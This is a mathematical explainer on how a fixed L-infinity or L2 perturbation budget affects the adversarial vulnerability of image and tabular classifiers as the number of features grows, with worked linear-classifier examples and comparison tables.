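# Does a fixed perturbation budget do less damage as the number of features grows? L-infinity budgets in high-dimensional input spaces

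## What does it mean for damage to grow or shrink with the number of features?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. The input is a list of numbers, called features. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, one brightness value per pixel. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until the classifier gives the right class for most of a large set of labelled examples.

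An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed one for GoogLeNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. They changed the features of a photograph by 0.007, which on the network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person would not notice the difference, but the network assigned the photograph to a different class.

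Tabular data can be attacked in the same way. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that grades borrowers by income, credit history and debt, where an attack succeeds if it moves a "low-risk" borrower into any other grade. Columns that hold words must first be converted to numbers, usually by one-hot encoding, which replaces a column such as marital status with a separate 0-or-1 feature for each possible answer. This takes the Adult dataset of census records from 14 columns to 105 features, so the number of features, d, is partly chosen by whoever prepares the data.

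An attacker with no limits could turn any picture into any other, so researchers limit the size of the change. The question is whether a fixed limit allows more or less damage as the number of features, d, grows. To answer it, we have to specify how we measure the change and the damage, what stays fixed, and where the extra features come from.

### Measuring the change

A norm is a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. For example, an attacker might change an input with three features by raising the first by 0.02, lowering the second by 0.01 and raising the third by 0.02.

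- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 0.02.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) = √0.0009 = 0.03.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the changes, again ignoring signs: 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The change above exactly meets an L-infinity budget of 0.02 but exceeds an L2 budget of 0.02, because its L2 length is 0.03. The per-feature distortion is the L2 length divided by the square root of d, which here is 0.03/√3, or about 0.017.

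A budget also needs a unit. Images have a natural one because pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives 8/255, about 3% of that range, as the common L-infinity budget on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Tabular data has no such convention. Two recent papers on software that detects malicious network traffic both use a budget of ε = 0.05, but on different scales. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses it to mean 5% of each feature's normalised range. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a logarithmic scale, on which a step of 0.05 multiplies a typical feature (strictly, one plus its absolute value) by 1.18 and a step of 0.5 multiplies it by 5.

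### Measuring the damage

Most attacks rely on the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. The loss is high when the classifier gives the right class a low probability. Its gradient is a list of how fast the loss changes with each feature.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A linear classifier such as logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so no other change within the same L-infinity budget does more harm to it. For a neural network, FGSM is a quick approximation of the most harmful change.

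Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents as the multi-step version of FGSM, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. After each step, it brings the input back within the budget. For an L-infinity budget, this means moving any feature that has changed by more than ε back to within ε of its original value.

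The damage from such an attack can be measured in several ways. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, define adversarial damage as the average rise in loss after an attack within the budget. If the loss counts errors, damage is the fall in accuracy. In an example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate under FGSM, at ε = 0.25 on pixels that run from 0 to 1.

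For most other losses, the two measures can give different results. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out, multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant doesn't change its decisions, but it does change the usual training loss and therefore the measured damage. In their experiments, the error rate on unseen images kept falling through training, while the loss on those images began to rise at around the fortieth pass through the data. A larger rise in loss at a larger d may therefore reflect a more confident model that makes no more mistakes than before.

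Security papers mostly report the attack success rate. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, define it by the predictions that flip from right to wrong. The formula He and colleagues print counts every input that ends up wrong, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack. Their logistic regression is right about 64% of the time on the Higgs dataset, so an attack that changes nothing would score about 36% by that formula. When datasets differ in starting accuracy, comparing them by this formula partly compares those accuracies.

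Minimum distortion is the size of the smallest change to an input that causes an error, so a low value means a vulnerable model. Unlike success rate, it has no ceiling, so it can distinguish between two models that both fail on every input. But it is a length, which is awkward to compare between inputs with different numbers of features.

### What stays fixed

A "fixed" budget can mean at least three things: the attacker's ε stays the same, the typical change per feature stays the same, or the change stays in the same proportion to the size of the input. Under L-infinity, the first two are nearly equivalent. Under L1 and L2 they differ, because the same change per feature makes the whole perturbation longer when there are more features. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore enlarge L1 and L2 budgets as the number of features grows, and they show that for images this also preserves the ratio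 between the length of the input and the length of the perturbation. The second and third meanings may not agree for tabular data. If the new columns are nearly always zero, as counts of rare words in an email would be, a constant change per feature makes the perturbation larger relative to the input.

An old dispute about feature selection, which means discarding the less useful features before training, depends on this choice. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) score a spam filter by the average number of words a spammer must alter to get a message through. A spammer may need fewer alterations when the dictionary is smaller, so they conclude that discarding features can weaken security. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) had already objected to an earlier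 version of this argument because it compares totals between models of different sizes. They trained logistic regressions to tell handwritten 7s from 9s, using between 10 and 784 pixels, and measured the minimum distortion both ways.

| Norm of the attack | Total minimum distortion, from 10 to 784 features | Minimum distortion normalised for d |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | roughly triples | falls |
| L2 | rises at first, then stays level | falls about sevenfold |
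| L-infinity | falls about tenfold | falls about tenfold |

The middle column gives three different answers for the same classifiers and the same digits. In the right-hand column more features mean less resistance under every norm. (Bao and colleagues put the normalised fall for L1 at fourfold. A threefold rise in the total, spread over 78 times as many features, would imply a fall of about 26 times, so only the direction of that entry is safe.)

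Both columns are valid. A spammer who pays for each altered word cares about the total, while the change per feature seems the better guide to whether anyone would notice. In support of the second view, Bao and colleagues found that adversarial inputs differed more, statistically, from genuine ones when the model used fewer features. However, their experiment varied more than d. They obtained the smaller models by penalising the sum of the absolute weights more heavily, which removes some weights and changes the rest, so some of the small models' resistance may come from the changed weights rather than the smaller d.

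Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) also use a normalised measure in their work on neural networks, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They express the L2 budget as a mean squared change, which is the square of the per-feature distortion. They find that an attacker needs less per-feature distortion to reach a given success rate as image resolution rises.

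### Where the extra features come from

Two datasets can have the same number of features d and differ in everything else, and there are several ways to increase d.

New features may carry substantial evidence about the class or very little. elShehaby and Matrawy ranked the features of network-traffic records by importance and trained detectors on the top 12, then the top 30, and so on up to all 123. The first 12 account for about 95% of the total importance, so nearly all the rest are weak. At ε = 0.1 and 0.3, the attack success rate fell between 12 and 30 features and rose after that. Whether adding features appears to help the detector therefore depends on the range of feature counts tested.

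A feature that is pure noise is the limiting case. Bao and colleagues illustrate it with a toy dataset of ten points per class, in which one feature separates the classes and the other has the same distribution in both. A classifier trained on the useful feature alone draws its boundary close to the ideal one. Adding the useless feature tilts the boundary to fit chance patterns in the twenty points, and an attacker can exploit the gap between the tilted boundary and the ideal one.

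Copying pixels adds features without adding information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by repeating pixels. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) contains a theorem about the same operation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. If every possible classifier of the original digits is open to attack with some probability at an L2 budget of ε, then every classifier of digits enlarged b times per side is open to attack with at least that probability at a budget of bε. Doubling the sides makes d four times as large and the L2 budget twice as large, so the distortion per feature is unchanged. The enlarged digits therefore look safer when the budget is measured by total length, but the unavoidable part of their vulnerability is the same when it is measured by change per feature.

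Raising an image's resolution adds pixels that are partly copies of existing ones and partly new evidence, since a sharper photograph shows real detail but its neighbouring pixels are more alike. To study this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrink high-resolution images in stages, so that d varies while the subject matter stays the same.

The least controlled comparison is between different datasets. The eleven datasets of He and colleagues have from 5 to 105 features. On Electricity, which has only 14, all of their attacks succeeded against nearly every kind of model, while on Adult, which has 105, the weaker attacks were clearly less successful than the stronger ones. This is weak evidence that a large d helps, because the two datasets have almost nothing in common. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* compares digits with CIFAR-10 photographs at similar dimension and finds the photographs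 far more susceptible, which it attributes to their greater complexity.

### Two intuitions

One argument is that an attack does less damage when the input has more features. If a classifier relies on many features to identify a class, no single one matters much, and the attacker has to change many of them. Zhang and colleagues describe a measure of this, weight evenness, which is higher when a linear classifier spreads its weights more equally. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) applies the idea to Android malware detection, with a training method that evens out the weights so that an attacker must manipulate more features to escape detection.

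Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker move each added feature by the full ε and choose the direction. They wrote that in a linear classifier, many changes that are each negligible alone can add up to a large shift in the output, and that if the weights keep the same average size, the shift in the score grows in proportion to d. Random noise with the same ε has no comparable effect because its changes to the score mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses changes that all move the score in the same direction.

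Part of the disagreement depends on the kind of attacker. The idea that more features dilute the damage is natural when the attacker has a limited total to distribute, such as a number of words, but it is much less convincing when every feature has its own allowance. This doesn't settle the L-infinity case, because the evidence for the correct class, like the effect of the perturbation, is a sum over features and can grow as features are added. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues remark that for image classification "higher resolution should help, not hurt", and they criticize the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues for assuming that typical weights stay the same size as inputs grow. Which sum grows faster depends on how fast the weights shrink and how much real evidence the new features add.

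## How large is the same budget in a high-dimensional space?

A perturbation budget defines the region around an input that an attacker can reach. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, each feature can move up or down by ε independently, so the region is a cube with sides of length 2ε. Under an L2 budget of ε, the region is a ball that touches the cube's faces but leaves out the space towards its corners. With two features, the ball is a circle that fills 79% of the square. With ten features, it fills about 0.25% of the cube, and the share keeps falling towards zero as the number of features grows.

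### How far away the corners are

The centre of each face of the L-infinity ball is at a distance ε from the original input. At a corner, all d features have moved by the full ε, so the L2 distance is √(dε²) = ε√d. The table gives the corner distance for ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 on pixels that run from 0 to 1.

| Input | Number of features (d) | L2 distance to a corner | L1 distance to a corner |
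|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale digit, 28 by 28 | 784 | 0.88 | 24.6 |
| Small colour picture, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 4,722 |

The most any feature can move is the same in the first and last rows, but the L2 distance is 14 times as long in the last. Corners matter in practice because FGSM moves every feature by ε, which puts its result at a corner. A random point inside the cube is, on average, about 58% as far from the center as a corner is, so corners are not unusually far out compared with the rest of the cube.

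### How far apart inputs are

Longer perturbations are to be expected if other distances in the space grow too. Images with d pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* points out that the L2 distance between opposite corners of this cube is √d, and therefore treats L2 budgets that grow in proportion to √d as reasonable. The L-infinity distance between opposite corners is 1 for any d, so an L-infinity budget of 1 would let an attacker turn any image into any other.

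Typical distances behave in the same way. The squared difference between two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. Over d features the squares add up to about d/6, so the L2 distance between two random points is about √(d/6). The L-infinity distance is the largest of the d differences. A given difference exceeds 1 − t with probability only t², but among thousands of features at least one difference is almost certain to be close to 1. On average, the largest is about 1 − 0.89/√d.

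| d | Typical L2 distance | Share covered by an L2 budget of 1 | Typical L-infinity distance | Share covered by an L-infinity budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 11.4 | 8.7% | 0.97 | 3.2% |
| 3,072 | 22.6 | 4.4% | 0.98 | 3.2% |
| 150,528 | 158 | 0.6% | 1.00 | 3.1% |

As the number of features d grows, a fixed L2 budget covers a shrinking share of the width of the space, while a fixed L-infinity budget covers a constant share, even when measured in L2. Dividing the L-infinity budget's corner distance, ε√d, by the width, √(d/6), gives ε√6, which is 7.7% when ε = 8/255 for any d.

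Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, unlike the coordinates of a random point, so the exact distances between photographs will differ from those in the table. The growth with √d requires only that the average squared difference per pixel stays roughly the same, which is plausible when the same pictures are stored at different resolutions. The L-infinity column deserves less weight because a single pixel that is black in one picture and white in the other puts the two at distance 1, however similar they are elsewhere.

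Many tabular features have no fixed range, and each is often standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, compare the two norms for such inputs. The average squared L2 length equals d, the number of features, while the largest absolute value grows only like the square root of log d. For independent, normally distributed features, increasing d from 784 to 150,528 raises the typical length from 28 to 388, but the typical largest absolute value only from about 3.4 to about 4.6. A fixed L-infinity budget therefore shrinks only very slowly relative to the largest value.

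Ribeiro and Schön also show how data preparation can change the effective budget even when ε is fixed. Suppose an analyst divides every input by √d, to keep its length constant as features are added, and multiplies the model's weights by √d to keep its predictions the same. An attack with budget ε on the rescaled inputs then does as much harm as an attack with budget ε√d on the original ones. An experiment that holds ε fixed after such rescaling therefore tests a budget that grows with d in the original units.

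### Converting a budget from one norm to another

Suppose that each of d features changes by the same amount c. The Lp norm, which includes L1 and L2 as the cases p = 1 and p = 2, is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the changes. Here that is (d·cᵖ)^(1/p), or c·d^(1/p). Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore convert budgets by the rule

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p),

which multiplies the L-infinity budget by √d to get an L2 budget and by d to get an L1 budget. These are the corner distances in the first table.

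The rule holds constant the per-feature size of an evenly spread change, but it doesn't make the permitted regions equal. For any change, the L2 norm lies between the L-infinity norm and √d times the L-infinity norm, and the L1 norm lies between the L2 norm and √d times the L2 norm. A change to one feature meets both lower bounds, and an evenly spread change meets both upper bounds. The rule uses the upper bounds, so converting an L-infinity budget to L2 or L1 lets an attacker who concentrates the change on a few features change them much more. At d = 3,072, the L-infinity budget of 8/255 never allows a pixel value to go from 0 to 1. The matching L2 budget of 1.74 allows that for three features, and the matching L1 budget of 96.4 allows it for 96. At d = 150,528, the numbers rise to 148 and 4,722, but they remain about 0.1% and 3.1% of all features.

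Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that the rule also preserves the ratio of perturbation length to image length. They ask which Lp budget keeps every permitted change within a fixed fraction of the image's L2 length. Resizing or cropping a natural image leaves its average squared pixel value roughly unchanged, so its L2 length grows like √d, and the same rule follows for L2 and L-infinity. They state the result for L1 as well, but it fails there. A change to a single feature has the same size under L1 and L2, so an L1 region fits inside an L2 ball of radius R only if its budget is at most R, whereas their formula gives R√d. The rule therefore preserves the ratio under L1 for evenly spread changes but not for the concentrated ones that an L1 attacker would choose.

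### Random and worst-case changes

A cube in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, and for most classifiers nearly all of them are harmless. A linear classifier shows why. It computes a score, which is the weighted sum of the features, and its decision depends on whether that score is above or below a threshold.

Two norms of the weight vector w quantify the contrast that Goodfellow and colleagues drew between attacks and random noise. An attacker who moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm. If a coin toss decides each feature's direction instead, the score typically shifts by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm. Both perturbed inputs are corners of the same cube, at the same L2 distance from the original input.

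The ratio of the worst-case change in the score to the typical change from random signs is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. For weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average absolute weight is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The worst case then moves the score by about 0.8σεd and random signs move it by about σε√d, so the ratio is about √(2d/π). That is about 22 at d = 784, 44 at d = 3,072 and 310 at d = 150,528.

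Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove a version of this for noise drawn from inside the cube. They measure robustness to noise as the smallest scale at which the noise changes the class with some small chosen probability. Up to constants that don't depend on d, this scale exceeds the worst-case minimum distortion by the same factor, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The constants still affect the actual numbers. If a classifier has 3,072 Gaussian weights and the worst-case change is just large enough to push an input over the threshold, then the threshold is 44 standard deviations away for random signs of the same size. Occasional errors don't require noise 44 times larger, since noise about 20 times larger would cross the threshold 1.5% of the time.

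The ratio depends on how many features the classifier uses, which may be far fewer than d. Franceschi and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that uses one feature and ignores the others. The problem is then one-dimensional, so the ratio is 1. If k features have equal weight and the rest have none, the ratio is √k, and adding more ignored features does not change it.

In an earlier result for L2, the factor doesn't depend on the weights. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compare the shortest change that crosses a linear classifier's decision boundary with a change in a random direction. When the number of features, d, is large, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the shortest route, so only about 1/√d of the change's length is towards the boundary. The random change must therefore be about √d times as long, or nearly 400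 times for a photograph with 150,528 features.

They also consider an attacker who can search for the worst change only within m randomly chosen independent directions. The factor then drops to √(d/m), so an attacker limited to 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one. Most of the apparent robustness to random noise in high dimensions therefore disappears once an attacker can search even a small fraction of the directions.

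Neural networks can have curved boundaries, so the proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat close to the input. The permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to m/d, so the condition becomes stricter as features are added. Fawzi and colleagues tested image classifiers in 2016 with m between a hundredth and a quarter of d, and found average distances within 10% of the prediction. Franceschi and colleagues tested fully random noise in 2018 on VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs, and their estimate also matched the results well.

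Against a classifier that uses most of its features, a fixed L-infinity budget ε works much like an L2 budget that grows with √d. Each corner of the L-infinity cube is at L2 distance ε√d from the center, and there are so many corners that one lies roughly in the direction of a linear classifier's weight vector. With Gaussian weights, moving to that corner changes the score about 80% as much as the most effective perturbation of the same L2 length.

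The ratio of worst-case to random effect can grow with d even when worst-case damage doesn't, so the ratio alone can't establish whether damage grows. If the weights shrink like 1/√d as features are added, random changes keep a constant effect on the score and the worst case grows like √d. If the weights shrink like 1/d, the worst case stays constant and the effect of random changes shrinks like 1/√d. The ratio grows like √d in both cases.

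Comparing an L-infinity change with an L2 length can make the change look smaller as d grows, even if it stays the same relative to a typical feature value. Petersen and Zech (2025), in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, note that an L-infinity change of 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁ is enough to flip a linear classifier whose score for input x is w·x. They argue that for random weights and large d, |w·x|/‖w‖₁ is much smaller than the L2 length of the input. But for images, that length grows like √d. For Gaussian weights, their upper limit on |w·x|/‖w‖₁ is about 1.25 times the root-mean-square feature value for every d. Their argument does show that the minimum distortion shrinks as d grows if the input length is fixed, which is the case they have in mind when they assume a "moderate Euclidean norm". To tell whether it also shrinks for images, one would have to know how far real scores fall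 below the limit.

### What copying pixels does to robustness

When a picture is enlarged by copying its pixels, d grows and the answer can be worked out exactly. Replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels multiplies d by b². A new classifier can average each block, separately for each colour, and pass the averages to the old classifier. On unattacked enlarged pictures, its outputs match those of the old classifier on the originals.

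Suppose no L-infinity change of size r or less can make the old classifier err on a given picture. If an attacker changes each pixel of the enlarged picture by at most r, each block average also changes by at most r, so the old classifier still gives the right answer. Conversely, an attacker can copy any successful change to the small picture into the blocks, where it works just as well and has the same L-infinity size. Enlarging the picture therefore leaves the minimum L-infinity distortion unchanged.

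Under L2, copying a change repeats each squared term b² times, which multiplies the length by b. No smaller attack exists, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so a change of length L to the enlarged picture moves the averages by a total length of at most L/b. The minimum distortion is therefore exactly b times larger, and the same reasoning gives a factor of b² for L1. These factors match the conversion rule when d grows by a factor of b². For pictures enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels per side, b is 8, so L-infinity robustness is unchanged, L2 robustness is 8 times higher and L1 robustness is 64 times higher.

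Averaging b² independent random changes shrinks their typical size by a factor of b, so the new classifier tolerates random noise about b times as strong, while its worst case under an L-infinity attack is unchanged. This is the second of the two ways the ratio can rise.

The argument proves that increasing d need not reduce robustness to a fixed L-infinity budget, at least when the new features are copies. It doesn't prove that every classifier of enlarged pictures is as robust. For example, a classifier could replace the plain average of each two-by-two block with a sum that gives the four copies weights of 1, 1, −1 and 0. Since the weights add up to 1, the sum still returns the original pixel value when all four copies agree, so accuracy on unattacked pictures stays the same. But an attacker can now move the sum by 3ε by raising the first two copies by ε and lowering the third by ε, so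 the minimum distortion under L-infinity falls to a third of its old value.

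## When does a fixed budget do more damage to a linear classifier as features are added?

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights and b is a constant, and the sign of the score decides between two classes. If the classes are labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. An attack on a correctly classified input succeeds if it pushes the margin below zero.

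### The largest shift a budget allows

A change δ to the input moves the score by w·δ, the sum of each feature's change times its weight. Under an L-infinity budget no feature can change by more than ε, so

|w·δ| ≤ Σ|w_j||δ_j| ≤ ε Σ|w_j| = ε‖w‖₁.

The attacker reaches this limit by moving every feature by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, covers the other norms:

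|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm of the weights in this formula is the dual of the norm that defines the budget. For each norm, Ribeiro and Schön give a perturbation that turns the inequality into an equality, so the largest shift is exactly ε times the dual norm of the weights. The last column of the table gives this shift for weights 3, −4 and 0 and a budget of 0.1.

| Budget | Dual norm of the weights | Most harmful change | Largest shift |
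|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1 (sum of sizes) | every feature moves by ε | 0.7 |
| L2 | L2 (length) | each feature moves in proportion to its weight | 0.5 |
| L1 | L-infinity (largest size) | the whole budget goes to the feature with the largest weight | 0.4 |

An attacker can change the decision on an input when this shift is at least as large as the absolute value of the score. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) proves the equivalent result that the minimum distortion needed to change the decision is |w·x + b|/‖w‖_q.

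### Growth with d, with √d, or not at all

The shift from an L-infinity attack grows in proportion to the number of features d, as Goodfellow and colleagues claim, only if the weights keep the same scale as d grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that neural networks normally start training with weights of typical size 1/√d, which makes the shift grow like √d.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise a different objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, arguing that the score also grows in proportion to d, so the ratio of the shift to the score stays constant.

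These corrections are easier to reconcile if the shift is measured relative to the score, because the scale of the weights doesn't matter by itself. Halving every weight halves both the shift and the score, so every decision stays the same. If the features are independent with mean zero, and the weights have no particular relation to them, the contributions to the score mostly cancel. The ratio of the shift to the score then grows like √d, whether the weights stay the same size or shrink. Tanay and Griffin's constant ratio requires contributions that add up instead of cancelling, as they do when the weights match a pattern that the images of a class share. The ratio doesn't grow in proportion to d in either case.

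An error rate also depends on how much the margins vary between inputs. If they follow a normal distribution with mean M and standard deviation S, the error rate under attack is

Φ(−(M − ε‖w‖_q)/S),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, use this formula for two classes with normally distributed features. The attack subtracts a fixed amount from every margin, and the damage depends on how many margins were smaller than that amount. Adding features can change the average margin, the spread and the dual norm, and the answer depends on which of them changes fastest.

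### Equally strong features

In a simple model, the two classes are equally common, and each feature equals yμ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The value of μ sets how strongly each feature indicates the class. The classifier averages the features, so every weight is 1/d.

The average margin is μ, and averaging shrinks the spread to 1/√d. The dual norm is 1 for an L-infinity budget and 1/√d for an L2 budget. Substituting these into the formula gives

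- without an attack: Φ(−μ√d)
- under an L-infinity budget: Φ(−(μ − ε)√d)
- under an L2 budget: Φ(−(μ√d − ε)).

According to a theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues that Dan and colleagues restate, no classifier, linear or not, has a lower error than averaging under an L-infinity attack when ε is below μ, and none does better than guessing when ε is μ or more. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves the corresponding result for L2, where the limit is μ√d.

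With μ = 0.2, a classifier that uses a single feature is wrong 42% of the time, but one that averages 100 features is wrong only 2.3% of the time. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 halves the average margin and raises the 100-feature classifier's error to 15.9%. With 400 features, the same budget still halves the average margin, but the margin's standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so fewer margins fall below zero and the error under attack is 2.3%. A budget of 0.3 makes the average margin negative. The smaller standard deviation then leaves more margins below zero, so going from 100 to 400 features raises the error from 84% to 98%.

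So under an L-infinity budget, more features help only if ε is below μ. An L2 budget has no such threshold, because μ√d eventually exceeds any fixed ε. An L2 budget of 3 produces an error of 84% with 100 features, the same as the L-infinity budget of 0.3, but 15.9% with 400.

The answer also depends partly on how damage is measured. At the L-infinity budget of 0.1, the error under attack falls steadily as features are added, but the increase in error caused by the attack rises from 4 percentage points with one feature to a peak of 16 with about 46, then falls to 2.3 with 400. The ratio of error with an attack to error without one is 7 with 100 features and about 700 with 400, because the error without an attack falls even faster. Dan and colleagues use this ratio and show that under L2 it can grow exponentially with d if the classes are far apart and the budget is large.

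Tanay and Griffin built an example of strong features from artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images gave weights close to zero to the pixels in the left half and nearly equal weights to those in the right half. An attacker had to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, which takes an L-infinity perturbation of half the pixel range. An image with a million pixels would require the same perturbation size.

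How much extra features help depends heavily on whether their noise is independent. Suppose the noise in any two features has a correlation of only 0.01. The variance of the average over d features is then 0.01 + 0.99/d, which never falls below 0.01. With μ = 0.2 and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the attacked error is 24% with 100 features and 18.5% with 400, and it levels off at 15.9% as more are added. With independent noise, it would fall to zero. Features in real data are often much more correlated than this, so the rapid improvement in the simple model is probably a best case.

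### The same evidence spread over more features

If the features become weaker as their number grows, with μ = 2/√d, the strength of each is 0.2 when d = 100, 0.1 when d = 400 and 0.04 when d = 2,500. Without an attack, the error is Φ(−2) = 2.3% for every d, because the extra features exactly offset the drop in each one's strength.

With d features, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 gives an attacked error of Φ(−(2 − 0.1√d)). The error is 15.9% with 100 features, 50% with 400 and 99.9% with 2,500. As d grows, the attacker can still move each feature by 0.1, but that amount becomes large compared with the evidence the feature carries. Under an L2 budget of 1, the attacked error is Φ(−(2 − 1)) = 15.9% for every d.

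*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar construction. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the class label y with probability p (for example 95%) and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If η is at least 3/√d, the average of the weak features identifies the class more than 99% of the time, so it is better evidence than the strong feature. But an L-infinity attacker with ε = 2η can change the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as in the other class, and the accuracy of their average drops below 1%.

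The budget in this construction shrinks as weak features are added, rather than staying fixed. With η = 3/√d, it is 0.6 for 100 weak features and 0.06 for 10,000. Even the smaller budget is enough to make the average of the weak features give the wrong class, while it hardly changes the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any classifier, however it uses the features. If a classifier's error without an attack is at most a, its accuracy under this attack is at most a·p/(1 − p). With p = 95%, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a lower ordinary accuracy of 95%, but it keeps that accuracy under attack as long as ε is less than 1.

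### Copies and useless features

Suppose instead that all d features are copies of a single feature, including its noise. Their average equals that feature, so the average margin stays at μ and the spread stays at 1. The dual norms are still 1 for L-infinity and 1/√d for L2. The attacked error is therefore Φ(−(μ − ε)) under L-infinity, which doesn't depend on d, and Φ(−(μ − ε/√d)) under L2, which falls towards the unattacked error Φ(−μ) as d grows. This agrees with the earlier result that enlarging a picture by copying pixels leaves its L-infinity robustness unchanged.

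The same happens when several features are each copied the same number of times. For example, when the 100 features with μ = 0.2 are copied to make 400 or 2,500, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 produces an error of 15.9% at all three sizes. The error under an L2 budget of 1 falls from 15.9% to 6.7% and then to 3.6%.

Finally, suppose that only k of the d features carry evidence, and the classifier averages those and gives the rest a weight of zero. The useless features then affect neither the score nor any norm of the weights, so the attacked error is Φ(−(μ − ε)√k) under L-infinity and Φ(−(μ√k − ε)) under L2 for any d.

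Useless features make a fixed L-infinity budget more damaging unless their weights are exactly zero or very close to it. Suppose a classifier has one useful feature of strength 2 and weight 1, plus 2,500 useless features with weights of 0.01. Without an attack, noise from the useless features only raises the error from 2.3% to 3.7%. But these features raise the L1 norm of the weights from 1 to 26, so an L-infinity budget of 0.1 shifts the score by 2.6 instead of 0.1, and the error under attack rises from 2.9% to 70%. The L2 norm only rises from 1 to 1.12, so the error under an L2 budget of 1 rises less, from 15.9% to 22%. Small leftover weights are common when a classifier learns from limited data.

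### The critical budget

The table compares the four cases, which all start from the same classifier with 100 features of strength 0.2. Cells with three numbers give the values for 100, 400 and 2,500 features; a single number applies to all three feature counts.

| Case | Error without attack | Error, L-infinity budget of 0.1 | Error, L2 budget of 1 | L-infinity budget for 50% error | L2 budget for 50% error |
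|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. More features of the same strength | 2.3%, 0.003%, about 0 | 15.9%, 2.3%, about 0 | 15.9%, 0.1%, about 0 | 0.2 | 2, 4, 10 |
| B. Same total evidence, weaker features | 2.3% | 15.9%, 50%, 99.9% | 15.9% | 0.2, 0.1, 0.04 | 2 |
| C. Exact copies | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9%, 6.7%, 3.6% | 0.2 | 2, 4, 10 |
| D. Useless features with zero weight | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.2 | 2 |

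As features are added, a fixed L-infinity budget does more damage only in case B, and a fixed L2 budget never does. With 100 features, the two attacks do equal damage. Because all the weights are equal, the most harmful corner of the L-infinity cube lies exactly in the direction of the weights, at an L2 distance of 0.1 × √100 = 1, which equals the L2 budget.

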